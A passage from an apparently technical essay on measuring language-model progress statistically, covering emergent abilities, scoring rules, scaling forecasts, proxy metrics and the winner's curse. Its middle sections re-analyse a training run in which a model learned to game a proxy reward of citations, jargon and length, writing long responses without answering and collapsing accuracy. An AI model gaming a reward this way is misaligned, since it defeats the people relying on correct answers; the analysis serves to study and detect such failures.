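| 80% | 10.7% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 34.9% | practically 0 |

Increasing per-step accuracy from 40% to 50% raises whole-answer accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, while an increase from 80% to 90% raises it by 24 points. Even if per-step accuracy rose at a constant rate, someone watching only whole answers would see almost no change for a long time and then a jump.

More attempts would let the developer distinguish 0.01% from 0.1%, but even with unlimited attempts, the measured scores would match the middle column, which still rises late. To see steady progress, the developer has to change the metric, for example by giving credit for each correct step. Scoring each step also gets more information from a small test. The 100 answers contain 1,000 steps, so a gain from 40% to 50% per step is about 4.5 standard errors if the steps are independent. Steps in the same answer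 probably tend to fail together, which would make the result less certain.

Although missing a rare success is a measurement error, a late rise in whole-answer accuracy is real. A developer who needs complete, correct answers gains almost nothing when the model goes from producing them 0.01% of the time to 0.1%. Scoring each step would show that the model is improving in a way that should eventually matter to the developer, but the product may still be useless today.

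Schaeffer and colleagues showed the effect of the metric by scoring the same GPT-3 outputs in two ways. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, exact-match accuracy jumped, but the number of tokens that had to change to make the answer correct fell smoothly. They also produced jumps deliberately by counting a success only when an image classifier got several images in a row right. Classifiers that had improved steadily then seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

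In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labeled by hand. One was exact match, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the correct option gets the highest probability, and otherwise none. If another option stays at 40%, the correct option's probability can rise from 10% to 30% without changing the score. The 92% figure suggests that the scoring rules produce the apparent jumps, but widely used rules would account for many jumps whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not shown that emergent abilities are impossible in language models.

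### Sampling until a success appears

A developer can get more attempts without writing more questions by having the model try each question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this approach in a method called PassUntil, described in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. The model keeps answering a question until r answers have passed an automatic check. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and capped the attempts at, for example, 100,000, which let them measure success rates around 0.001%.

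With r = 1, this estimate is too high on average, because an early lucky success produces a very large value. The average of 1/K is about 0.09% when the true rate is 0.01%, and about 0.69% when the true rate is 0.1%. A tenfold improvement therefore looks like one of about 7.5 times, though the direction of the trend is still correct. When r is at least 2, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias, apart from any effect of the cap.

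Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest model's success rate from the smaller models' results. They fitted a separate curve for each question, and used the loss on correct answers to help fit the curves for questions that small models almost never solved.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate | Relative error |
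|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a movie from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The abstract reports the 0.05% error, the lowest of the four. The emoji result is still informative, because even the largest model would fail all 100 attempts about 77% of the time. An ordinary test would probably have shown a flat line, but PassUntil found a rate that could be forecast to within a fifth.

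Sampling did not make every task predictable. The formula behind these forecasts is

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants fitted to each task. All-or-nothing scoring over ten equally hard steps only multiplies c by ten, so the same formula still applies. If some steps are harder than others, Hu and colleagues prove that growth slows relative to the formula, because the hardest steps increasingly limit success. Yet on five of eight tasks that required models to follow deliberately unusual patterns, success grew faster than the formula allows.

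They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve with two mechanisms fit better, but it also has more adjustable constants. Each task had only 20 questions, and they call their own test of the idea superficial. The result is still evidence against the view that multi-step scoring explains every sudden rise, but it doesn't establish what causes the exceptions.

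### Does a finer metric still measure the target?

PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing sets the floor. With four options, detecting a rise from 25% to 26% with 80% power takes about 14,700 questions at one answer each, more than the 14,042 in MMLU. Researchers therefore often use the probabilities the model gives to the options instead.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that these probabilities can improve without the model getting any better at telling right options from wrong ones. For example, the Brier score is the squared error of the probabilities, summed over the options. Suppose the correct answers are spread evenly over four options. A model that is always certain of the first option averages 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% averages half that, 0.75, though neither has learned anything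 about the questions. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 paper also found that abilities appeared once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and that this threshold remained when continuous metrics were used.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence on how much a finer metric helps. It defines a benchmark's signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores among comparable models, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, with both divided by the average score. If models average 43% and range from 40% to 46%, and the standard deviation between checkpoints is half a point, the signal-to-noise ratio is 12.

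They tested whether this ratio predicts which benchmarks are useful in small experiments. Using models trained on 25 collections of text, they compared pairs of collections and measured how often the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in this agreement across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it.

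Adding questions does not necessarily reduce this noise, which differs from the chance error in drawing test questions. Over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models, scores on the science test ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 points. Averaging scores from several checkpoints raised agreement from 68.9% to 71.3%, on average across 30 tasks. Removing poor questions also helped. A subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the whole test and improved agreement by 2.6 points.

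Changing the metric had a much larger effect. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits-per-byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table compares the two metrics. Agreement was measured between models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Agreement, usual score | Agreement, bits-per-byte |
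|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder math) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

On the two math tests, choosing training data by small models' usual scores worked about as well as a coin toss. Bits-per-byte was far more consistent across sizes, but their formula scores the small and large models on the same metric. High agreement therefore means that bits-per-byte in a small model predicts bits-per-byte in a large one, not that it predicts how many problems the large model solves. Hu and colleagues similarly object that smooth metrics in general don't explain a sudden rise in exact-match accuracy.

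### Loss and accuracy that part for other reasons

Better measurement does not always reveal a steady gain. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, accuracy got worse as loss fell, changed direction, was noisy, showed no visible trend, or jumped.

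The remaining 61% is not an estimate of how often loss and accuracy truly diverge, because a noisy or trendless curve may come from a weak test and a jump may come from all-or-nothing scoring. Tasks where accuracy falls are better candidates for real divergence, although each would need the kind of interval test described earlier.

Some flat results had ordinary explanations. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, accuracy showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but it trended upward in models with a wider range of losses. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but rose steadily in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues excluded SIQA because the evaluation software had contained wrong answers.

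How well loss predicts benchmark accuracy can also depend on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At any given loss on C4, the two groups had the same accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. But when loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models were much more accurate even at a worse loss. More test questions would not remove this difference, since loss on code depends on skills that HellaSwag hardly tests.

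This may explain why findings about loss seem to conflict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform very differently. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite other work in which models with the same loss had the same abilities, even across architectures, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. They assume this in their own study. Falling loss within a single pretraining run on a fixed data mixture is therefore better evidence of progress than lower loss in a comparison between models trained on different data.

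Even then, averaging the loss into one number may discard useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that forecasts accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

Poor tuning of small models can also hide a trend. In the 2026 experiments by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, even the scaling law for loss was invisible when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size. It became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, and the share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

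Random variation between training runs can also make scores jump as models get larger. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many small models trained on addition with different random seeds, then tested on longer problems than they had seen. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. With one seed per size, the curve looked smooth if successive models landed in the same cluster and sudden if one switched. More test questions would only make each run's score more precise, so researchers need several runs at each size to see what changes with scale.

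### Forecasting a score from below the floor

Small tests and all-or-nothing scoring can create apparent jumps, and some tasks do get worse as loss improves. The remaining dispute is over how many sharp rises persist after careful measurement, and whether anyone can forecast them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which, under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows simple power laws in compute. Lourie, Hu and Cho argue that researchers must check for such a law in each new setting.

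van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, avoid the choice between a score stuck at zero and a metric that may measure something else. They give the model part of a worked solution, and vary how much. Small models then get some answers right, and accuracy rises smoothly as the hints grow. A curve fitted to model size and hint level together can be read at zero hints, which gives a forecast for the original test.

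On GSM8K, one family of models scored near zero until training compute reached about 10²² FLOPs. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%. In the best forecasting method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token. Fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, this method predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. A standard scaling law predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, revealing part of the solution cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. That comparison includes only benchmarks on which some models scored zero and others scored above zero.

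The forecast also assumes that hints substitute for scale at a constant rate. If a new mechanism took over in larger models, as Hu and colleagues suspect, the curve fitted to smaller models could miss it.

A developer whose loss is falling while the score stays at zero can check for progress fairly easily by adding hints to the test. If accuracy with hints rises from one checkpoint to the next, the model is probably making progress that the original test doesn't detect, though it may only be getting better at using hints. If accuracy stays flat at every hint level, and the test is large enough to detect the expected gain, weak divergence becomes more likely.

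## A legal-reasoning run read checkpoint by checkpoint

Someone monitoring a training run has to judge each checkpoint without knowing what comes after it. On a finished plot, an early dip looks like the start of a later decline even if it happened by chance. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) gives enough results from one run to read it one checkpoint at a time.

They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 LegalBench tasks. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on the answer. It was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal jargon terms (0.7) and the length in words (0.3). They measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average, capped at 3. They also logged whether each answer was right, but did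 not use this in training.

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, eight in this case, and the program compares each response's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods used a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group average instead. Because only differences within the group matter, GRPO can reinforce a response for being longer than the other seven even if all eight are wrong.

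### Three checkpoints and 84 questions

The run lasted 476 steps, with 32 responses per step. Sahoo and Shenk report accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three early checkpoints:

| Step | Proxy reward | Right answers out of 84 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 42 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 37 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 28 | 33.3% |

They point out that the proxy rises and accuracy falls at every checkpoint, as on the falling part of Gao and colleagues' curve. But if accuracy had not changed, three measurements would still be in descending order about one time in six.

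The proxy figures are noisy too, because each averages only 32 responses to four questions from a single step. If the three features vary independently and as much as they did in the original model, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.2. The rise of 0.26 between steps 15 and 45 is then smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 0.3. In the full training log, however, the proxy clearly rose, averaging 1.02 over the second half of the run.

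For accuracy, the published totals allow only an unpaired comparison:

| Steps compared | Change (points) | 95% interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 30 | −6.0 | −21.0 to +9.1 | 0.44 |
| 30 and 45 | −10.7 | −25.4 to +3.9 | 0.15 |
| 15 and 45 | −16.7 | −31.4 to −2.0 | 0.03 |

At step 30, the developer would have to answer "inconclusive". The interval includes both a large loss and a large gain, and the minimum detectable effect of an unpaired test with 84 questions is about 22 points.

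At step 45, the comparison with step 15 gives a p-value of about 0.03, and the interval lies entirely below zero. On its own, this result would count as divergence. But the developer has made three comparisons, each of which could have produced a false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by three, which gives 1.7%. At that level, the interval runs from −34.6 to +1.3 points, so the verdict is still "inconclusive". A developer who had planned before training to make only the 15-to-45 comparison could use the uncorrected result.

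Results for each question would allow a paired test, which might change the verdict. Between steps 15 and 45, the number of right answers fell by 14. If, for example, 17 answers went from right to wrong and 3 went the other way, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.003. The drop would remain significant after the correction if no more than 30 of the 84 answers changed. If whether the model got a question right at one checkpoint was unrelated to whether it did at the other, about 42 answers would change, and the p-value would be about 0.04. Many changes are plausible because Sahoo and Shenk sampled the answers with considerable randomness and the model was no more accurate than a coin toss overall.

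A more precise baseline would also have helped. The original model scored 50.0% on a separate set of 320 questions from the same tasks. Comparing step 45 with that score instead of the step-15 score gives a p-value of about 0.004, if the two sets are equally difficult. A developer can measure the original model on many questions before training begins and reuse that score at every later checkpoint.

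The results for each question would also show whether the model lost correct answers by answering wrongly or by giving no answer in the required form. Before training, it gave an answer in that form 90% of the time on the 320 questions, and 56% of those answers were right. If missing answers alone explained the 17-point fall, the share of questions answered would have had to drop by about 30 points, which is nearly five standard errors on 84 questions. If missing answers were the cause, counting them could therefore have settled at step 45 what accuracy left open.

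### The collapse at the end of training

After training, Sahoo and Shenk tested the model on the 320 questions, 20 from each task. Accuracy had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that the original model had got right, and corrected 4 of the original's errors. The paired 95% interval for the change runs from −48.5 to −37.1 points, far beyond any harm margin a developer is likely to choose.

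This interval assumes that the questions are independent, but questions from the same task may not be. Treating the 16 tasks as the independent units raises the standard error from 2.9 to 4.4 points, and the fall in accuracy is still nearly ten standard errors. Accuracy fell on every task and reached zero on nine of them. The test shows that this run diverged, although Sahoo and Shenk trained with only one random seed and one set of reward weights.

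By this point, the trained model answered only 5 of the 84 held-out questions in the smaller test, and got one right. Those 84 questions were also easily enough to detect the final collapse, but too few to detect the smaller fall at the start.

The collapse does not prove that the fall at step 45 was real, because a chance dip followed by a real decline later could produce the same scores. Sahoo and Shenk report held-out accuracy only at the three early checkpoints and at the end of the run, so their figures don't show when the decline began.

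### Lost ability or missing answers

The trained model answered only 10.9% of the 320 questions in the required form. On one held-out question about a clause in a consumer contract, the original model correctly replied "Answer: Yes", while the trained model wrote 203 words about the clause without answering the question.

Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 55.6% to 65.7%. Sahoo and Shenk wrote in an earlier abstract that this showed the collapse was "not a capability failure but a strategic one". The full paper treats the rise only as weak evidence that the model could still reason about the questions.

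The trained model answered about 35 of the questions, so the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 49% to 79%. The interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −7 to +27 points. On the 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20%, which is one right out of five. A model that was still right 54.2% of the time would do that badly or worse about 14% of the time. Neither result shows that the model's ability changed or rules out a substantial loss.

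The trained model also answered a different mix of questions. More than half of its 35 answers came from two tasks, one on consumer contracts and one on whether a court had overruled an earlier case. If it had matched the original model's accuracy on each task, it would have gotten about 20.5 of the 35 right, or 59%. It got 23 right. The mix therefore accounts for about 3 of the 10 points by which accuracy appeared to rise. Within each task, the trained model may also have answered the easier questions.

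A limit on response length may explain the missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk limited each response to 256 tokens, in both training and testing, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. The reward for length continued up to about 308 words, more than the limit allows. Responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and 250 over the second half of the run. Many probably reached the limit before the model wrote its answer.

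Sahoo and Shenk also prove that never answering is optimal under this reward. Their proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length whether or not it includes an answer. Under that assumption, though, a long response earns the same reward with or without an answer, so never answering has an advantage only over a model that sometimes answers briefly. With the token limit, answering lowers the reward, because the answer takes up space that the model could use for text that earns more.

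The model may therefore have learned to avoid answering, or to write so much that its answer was cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say testing the same model with a higher limit would help distinguish these explanations. Asking more questions under the old limit would not help. If the developer wants correct answers within 256 tokens, the divergence is real under either explanation. If the target is legal reasoning ability, a test that marks every cut-off response as wrong doesn't measure it well.

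### How the scoring rule hides the collapse

Sahoo and Shenk propose four diagnostics for detecting this kind of failure. Two of them, a rolling correlation and the Regret Gap, compare the proxy with the target. Both use a different score for the target, which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The collapse barely changes this score. On the 320 questions, the original model got 160 right and 128 wrong, averaging +0.10, while the trained model got 23 right and 12 wrong, averaging +0.03.

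The change of −0.07 is only about 1.2 standard errors in an unpaired comparison. So on the same responses, accuracy clearly fell, but the change in the signed score is inconclusive. Guessing on a yes-or-no question averages zero on the signed score, the same as not answering, but 50% on accuracy. A developer has to decide before training which measure is appropriate. If a wrong legal answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the original model was already of little use, and losing its answers did little harm.

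### A correlation needs a starting value

The rolling correlation measures how closely the proxy and the signed score vary together across the latest 128 responses. Sahoo and Shenk say it should be near 1 for a healthy reward. In their run it stayed near zero, was often negative, and ended at −0.020. They conclude that the proxy's gains no longer tracked correctness.

A healthy run might have a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3. Even a normally distributed proxy that perfectly separated right from wrong answers, with equal numbers of each, would have a correlation of only about 0.8, and real rewards separate them much less well.

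Chance error in these correlations is large. For a correlation near zero, the standard error is about 1/√n, or 0.09 for 128 independent responses. The 95% interval around the final value runs from −0.19 to +0.15. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 128 responses come from only 16 questions. If the trained model answered as rarely in training as on the final test, only about 14 of the last 128 responses had a nonzero signed score.

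Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they track correlations between brain regions over short windows. In *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity*, Laumann, Snyder and Gratton (2024) simulated signals whose true correlation never changed. With less than two minutes of data, they could not distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.7. They recommend comparing the observed fluctuations with those from a model in which the correlation stays constant. In a training run, dips below zero mean little by themselves, since a constant true correlation of zero would produce negative estimates about half the time.

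Even a precise correlation of zero would not show that anything had changed, because the proxy may never have predicted correctness. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward on the original model's behavior, and reward hacking as optimization of such a proxy that leaves the true reward lower than the original model's. For example, average traffic speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but optimizing it can break that correlation.

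Citation count, jargon and length may not have met the first part of this definition. Sahoo and Shenk scored the original model's responses on a scale that depended almost entirely on length, and higher-scoring responses were slightly less likely to be right. If the correlation was near zero from the start, a later value near zero means the developer chose a bad reward and could have discovered this before training.

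To find out, the developer needs to measure the starting correlation on the original model's responses and report it with an interval. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 780 independent responses. Each later window needs enough responses to show a change from the starting value, for example about 170 to detect a fall from 0.3 to zero.

For GRPO, the developer should also calculate the correlation between length and correctness among responses to the same question. Suppose questions about contracts are easier than others and tend to produce longer responses. Length will then correlate with correctness across all questions, even if longer responses to any given question are no better. GRPO compares responses only within each question, so training cannot benefit from the overall correlation.

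A correlation within one window also doesn't directly measure how the averages of the proxy and the target change over time. Both averages could rise during training while the correlation in every window stayed near zero, so the developer still has to test whether the target itself changed.

### How noise makes the Regret Gap grow

The Regret Gap does measure changes over time. It is a version of the proxy-target gap that estimates the common scale from the run itself:

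Regret Gap = change in proxy − α × change in target

Here α is the slope from regressing the proxy on the target during the warm-up, the first 10% of training. Sahoo and Shenk assume that the two move together during this period. If the proxy and target keep moving together, the gap should stay at zero.

But noise in the target makes the estimated slope too small. The slope is the covariance of proxy and target divided by the variance of the target. If the measured target equals its true value plus independent noise, the noise doesn't change the covariance on average, but it does increase the variance. The estimated slope is therefore about

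α × λ, with λ = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

Berglund (2012), in *Regression dilution bias*, calls λ the reliability ratio. It lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as noise increases. Noise in the proxy makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it.

On a healthy run, the proxy's true gain is α times the target's gain. With the shrunken slope, the gap becomes

α × target gain − λα × target gain = (1 − λ) × proxy gain

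The gap therefore grows with the proxy even when nothing is wrong. If the target measurements are almost all noise, λ is near zero and the gap nearly equals the proxy's gain.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that on a healthy run, the proxy rises by 0.25 for every point of accuracy. Accuracy rises steadily by 3.5 points during the warm-up, so its standard deviation over that period is about 1 point. The developer measures accuracy many times, each time on 600 fresh questions and with a standard error of 2 points. The reliability ratio is 1²/(1² + 2²) = 0.2, so the estimated slope is about 0.05 instead of 0.25. Over the whole run, accuracy rises 8 points and the proxy rises 2.0. The gap should be zero but comes out at 2.0 − 0.05 × 8 = 1.6.

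| Questions per measurement | Standard error (points) | Reliability ratio | Estimated slope | Regret Gap on the healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 1.88 |
| 600 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 1.60 |
| 2,400 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| 9,600 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.40 |

Using the same questions every time would reduce the error, as it does in a paired comparison. Taking more measurements of the same quality would only make the estimate settle more precisely on the wrong slope.

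When the target falls, the shrunken slope has the opposite effect and understates the gap. If accuracy in the example had dropped 8 points while the proxy rose 2.0, the correct gap would be 4.0, but the estimate with 600 questions per measurement would be 2.4.

In the legal run, the final Regret Gap was 1.097. Sahoo and Shenk averaged the signed score over 128 responses, which leaves a standard error of at least 0.08. On the final test, the score changed by only 0.07 over the run. Even if all of that change had occurred steadily during the warm-up, the reliability ratio would have been about 0.05. The warm-up also contained only about 12 separate windows of 128 responses, so the estimated slope could have been far from its average value, or even had the wrong sign. The run did diverge, but with such a noisy slope, the Regret Gap adds little to what the rise in the proxy already shows.

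The warm-up assumption also conflicts with Sahoo and Shenk's reading of the early checkpoints. Steps 15, 30 and 45 are all in the warm-up. If accuracy really fell over those steps while the proxy rose, the two were not moving together in the period meant to define healthy behavior. If the signed score fell too, the true slope was negative, and a later fall in the target would make the Regret Gap smaller.

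### Correcting the slope

The standard correction divides the estimated slope by the reliability ratio. In the example, 0.05/0.2 gives the true slope of 0.25, and the gap on the healthy run returns to zero. In a simulation with the same reliability of 0.2, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* found that the uncorrected estimate was 80% too small, which matches the formula.

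To estimate the reliability ratio, the developer can measure the target twice at the same checkpoints, with independent samples. The slope from a regression of the second measurements on the first is one estimate. For an accuracy score on fresh questions, the developer can also calculate the noise directly:

λ = 1 − (standard error)² / variance of the measured scores

In the example, the measured scores have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so λ = 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

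The correction removes the bias but can add a lot of uncertainty. In Berglund's example from a study of insulin, the uncorrected slope was −0.43 (95% interval −0.47 to −0.39). After a correction based on repeat measurements of 2% of the participants, it was −0.57 (interval −0.78 to −0.36). A training run has far fewer checkpoints than a medical study has patients. When λ is close to zero, a small error in estimating it can change the corrected slope severalfold, so the developer would do better to collect more target data.

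The correction also requires the errors in the two measurements to be independent. Berglund cites a dispute over whether this was true in a large study of salt and blood pressure. Independence is doubtful in the legal run because the proxy and signed score came from the same responses. A step that happened to include easy questions with long contract clauses could raise both. Measuring the proxy and target on separate sets of questions would avoid this.

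A developer who is only testing whether the slope differs from zero doesn't need the correction, because shrinking a slope doesn't change its sign or make a zero slope nonzero. Noise still lowers the test's power.

### Choosing a proxy from noisy past experiments

A developer with records of many earlier runs can check how well a proxy follows the target before using it. The obvious method is to correlate the measured changes in the two across runs. Independent noise makes this correlation too low, but noise shared by both measurements can make it much too high.

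Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, address this problem for A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. The company wants to know the long-term effect of a change but has to decide from short-term measures. In one of their simulated examples, the true effects on proxy and target have a correlation of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 each. The noise has twice that variance and a correlation of 0.7. The measured effects then have a correlation of

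(0.2 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.02) / (0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 0.53

Someone who used the measured correlation would think the proxy is far better than it is. This could happen in practice, because many of the short-term measures in the real data had noise correlations of about 0.6 with the long-term outcome.

Their method estimates the noise from the variation among users within each experiment. It then fits a model in which the spread of measured effects across experiments is the spread of true effects plus that noise. In the simulated example, this amounts to subtracting the noise from the top and bottom of the fraction, which leaves 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

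A proxy that follows the target well may still be too noisy to use. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define proxy quality as the correlation between the target's true effect and the proxy's measured effect:

quality = true correlation / √(1 + proxy noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

The best proxy depends on the size of the next experiment. Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.8 with the target and a ratio of noise variance to true variance of 3, while proxy B has a true correlation of 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.1. A's quality is 0.40 and B's is 0.48, so B is better. With ten times as much data, both noise ratios fall by a factor of ten. A's quality rises to 0.70 and B's to only 0.50, so A is better.

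The method can also combine several proxies, giving less weight to those that are noisy or duplicate one another. Tripuraneni and colleagues tested it on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system. On held-out experiments, the combined proxy had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of combining the same measures and 0.258 for the best single measure. The improvement is modest, and they couldn't check it against direct measurements of the true effects because they had none.

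To use this method for training runs, a developer would treat each past run as one experiment and estimate the noise in its proxy and target scores. Few developers have hundreds of comparable runs. The method also assumes that the next experiment comes from the same population as the past ones, and Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that it may fail when conditions change substantially. Training on a proxy can cause such a change. For example, if earlier runs recorded citation counts without rewarding them, more citations might have accompanied better answers, but that would not show what happens once a model can raise its reward just by adding citations.

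## Choosing the best score: a gap made by selection

A developer who saves ten checkpoints usually keeps the one with the highest score on the test questions. Each score may be unbiased, but the highest probably reflects luck as well as ability, so it overstates that checkpoint's true accuracy. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The chosen checkpoint's score tends to drop on new questions, an example of regression to the mean.

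The selection score is a proxy here because choosing the highest score pushes it up. A gap between that score and accuracy on new questions can look like divergence even when nothing is wrong with the scorer.

### Candidates of equal quality

Suppose two checkpoints have the same true accuracy, and their scores a and b have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error e. The higher score is

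max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first term is correct on average, so the overstatement comes entirely from the second. The difference a − b has a standard deviation of e√2. A normal variable centered on zero has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The higher score is therefore too high by an average of e/√π, or about 0.56e.

With K equally good candidates, the average overstatement is κ_K × e, where κ_K is the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The table shows the effect on checkpoints that are each tested on 100 questions and would all get 60% right in the long run.

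| Checkpoints compared | κ_K | Average best score, separate questions | Average best score, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 62.8% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 67.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72.3% | 66.9% |

The last column is lower because it includes only the luck that differs between checkpoints. An easy set of questions helps every checkpoint, so it doesn't affect which one wins. If any two checkpoints differ in correctness on 15% of the questions, as assumed here, the variance of their difference is 0.15 per question. Half of that comes from each checkpoint, so e is √(0.075/100), or 2.7 points instead of 4.9.

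### Candidates that really differ

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, extend the calculation to candidates of different quality. They study programs that propose changes to themselves, score the changes on a small set of questions, and keep the best one if it beats the current version. If the program considers K candidates, the measured gain of the best one overstates its true gain by an average of

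(1 − h²) × σ × κ_K + E[c]

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, and e is the standard deviation of the error specific to each candidate. The measured gains within a group therefore have a standard deviation of σ = √(s² + e²), and h² = s²/σ² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The error c is common to all the candidates, because the program compares them with the same current version on the same questions. Its average, E[c], is zero if the questions are new. If the candidates are equally good, s and h² are zero, and the formula reduces to κ_K × e.

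Suppose a program compares four candidates on 16 new questions. The candidates' true gains average −7 points with a standard deviation of 7, so most candidates are harmful. These values are close to what Hu and Tang measured for one of their models. If the candidate-specific variance is 0.075 per question, e is √(0.075/16), or 6.8 points. Then σ is 9.8 points and h² is 0.51. On average, the top-scoring candidate's measured gain is 10.1 points above the group's average, but only 5.2 points of that lead are real. It therefore appears to gain about 3 points when it actually loses about 2. With 256 questions, the overstatement falls from 4.9 points to 0.4.

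The formula describes the best candidate whether or not the program adopts it. Keeping only candidates that show a gain makes the overstatement worse when most candidates are harmful. A single candidate whose true effect is a decline of one standard error will show a gain about 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured effect is 1.53 standard errors too high on average.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

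To test this, Hu and Tang had small Qwen2.5 models improve their own instructions for three tasks: labeling questions by the type of answer they call for (the TREC dataset), labeling bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction and lasted 20 generations. In each generation, the model read its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The program adopted the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions. The target was the score on 600 held-out questions.

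In exploratory runs with every candidate scored on held-out questions, the first rewrite often helped on TREC. After the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

The main study had five hypotheses, recorded before the first run, and used eight random seeds for each condition. The table gives averages for the basic rule of adopting any measured gain.

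| Model size and task | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy: 16 questions | Same gap: 256 questions | Held-out gain: 16 questions | Held-out gain: 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
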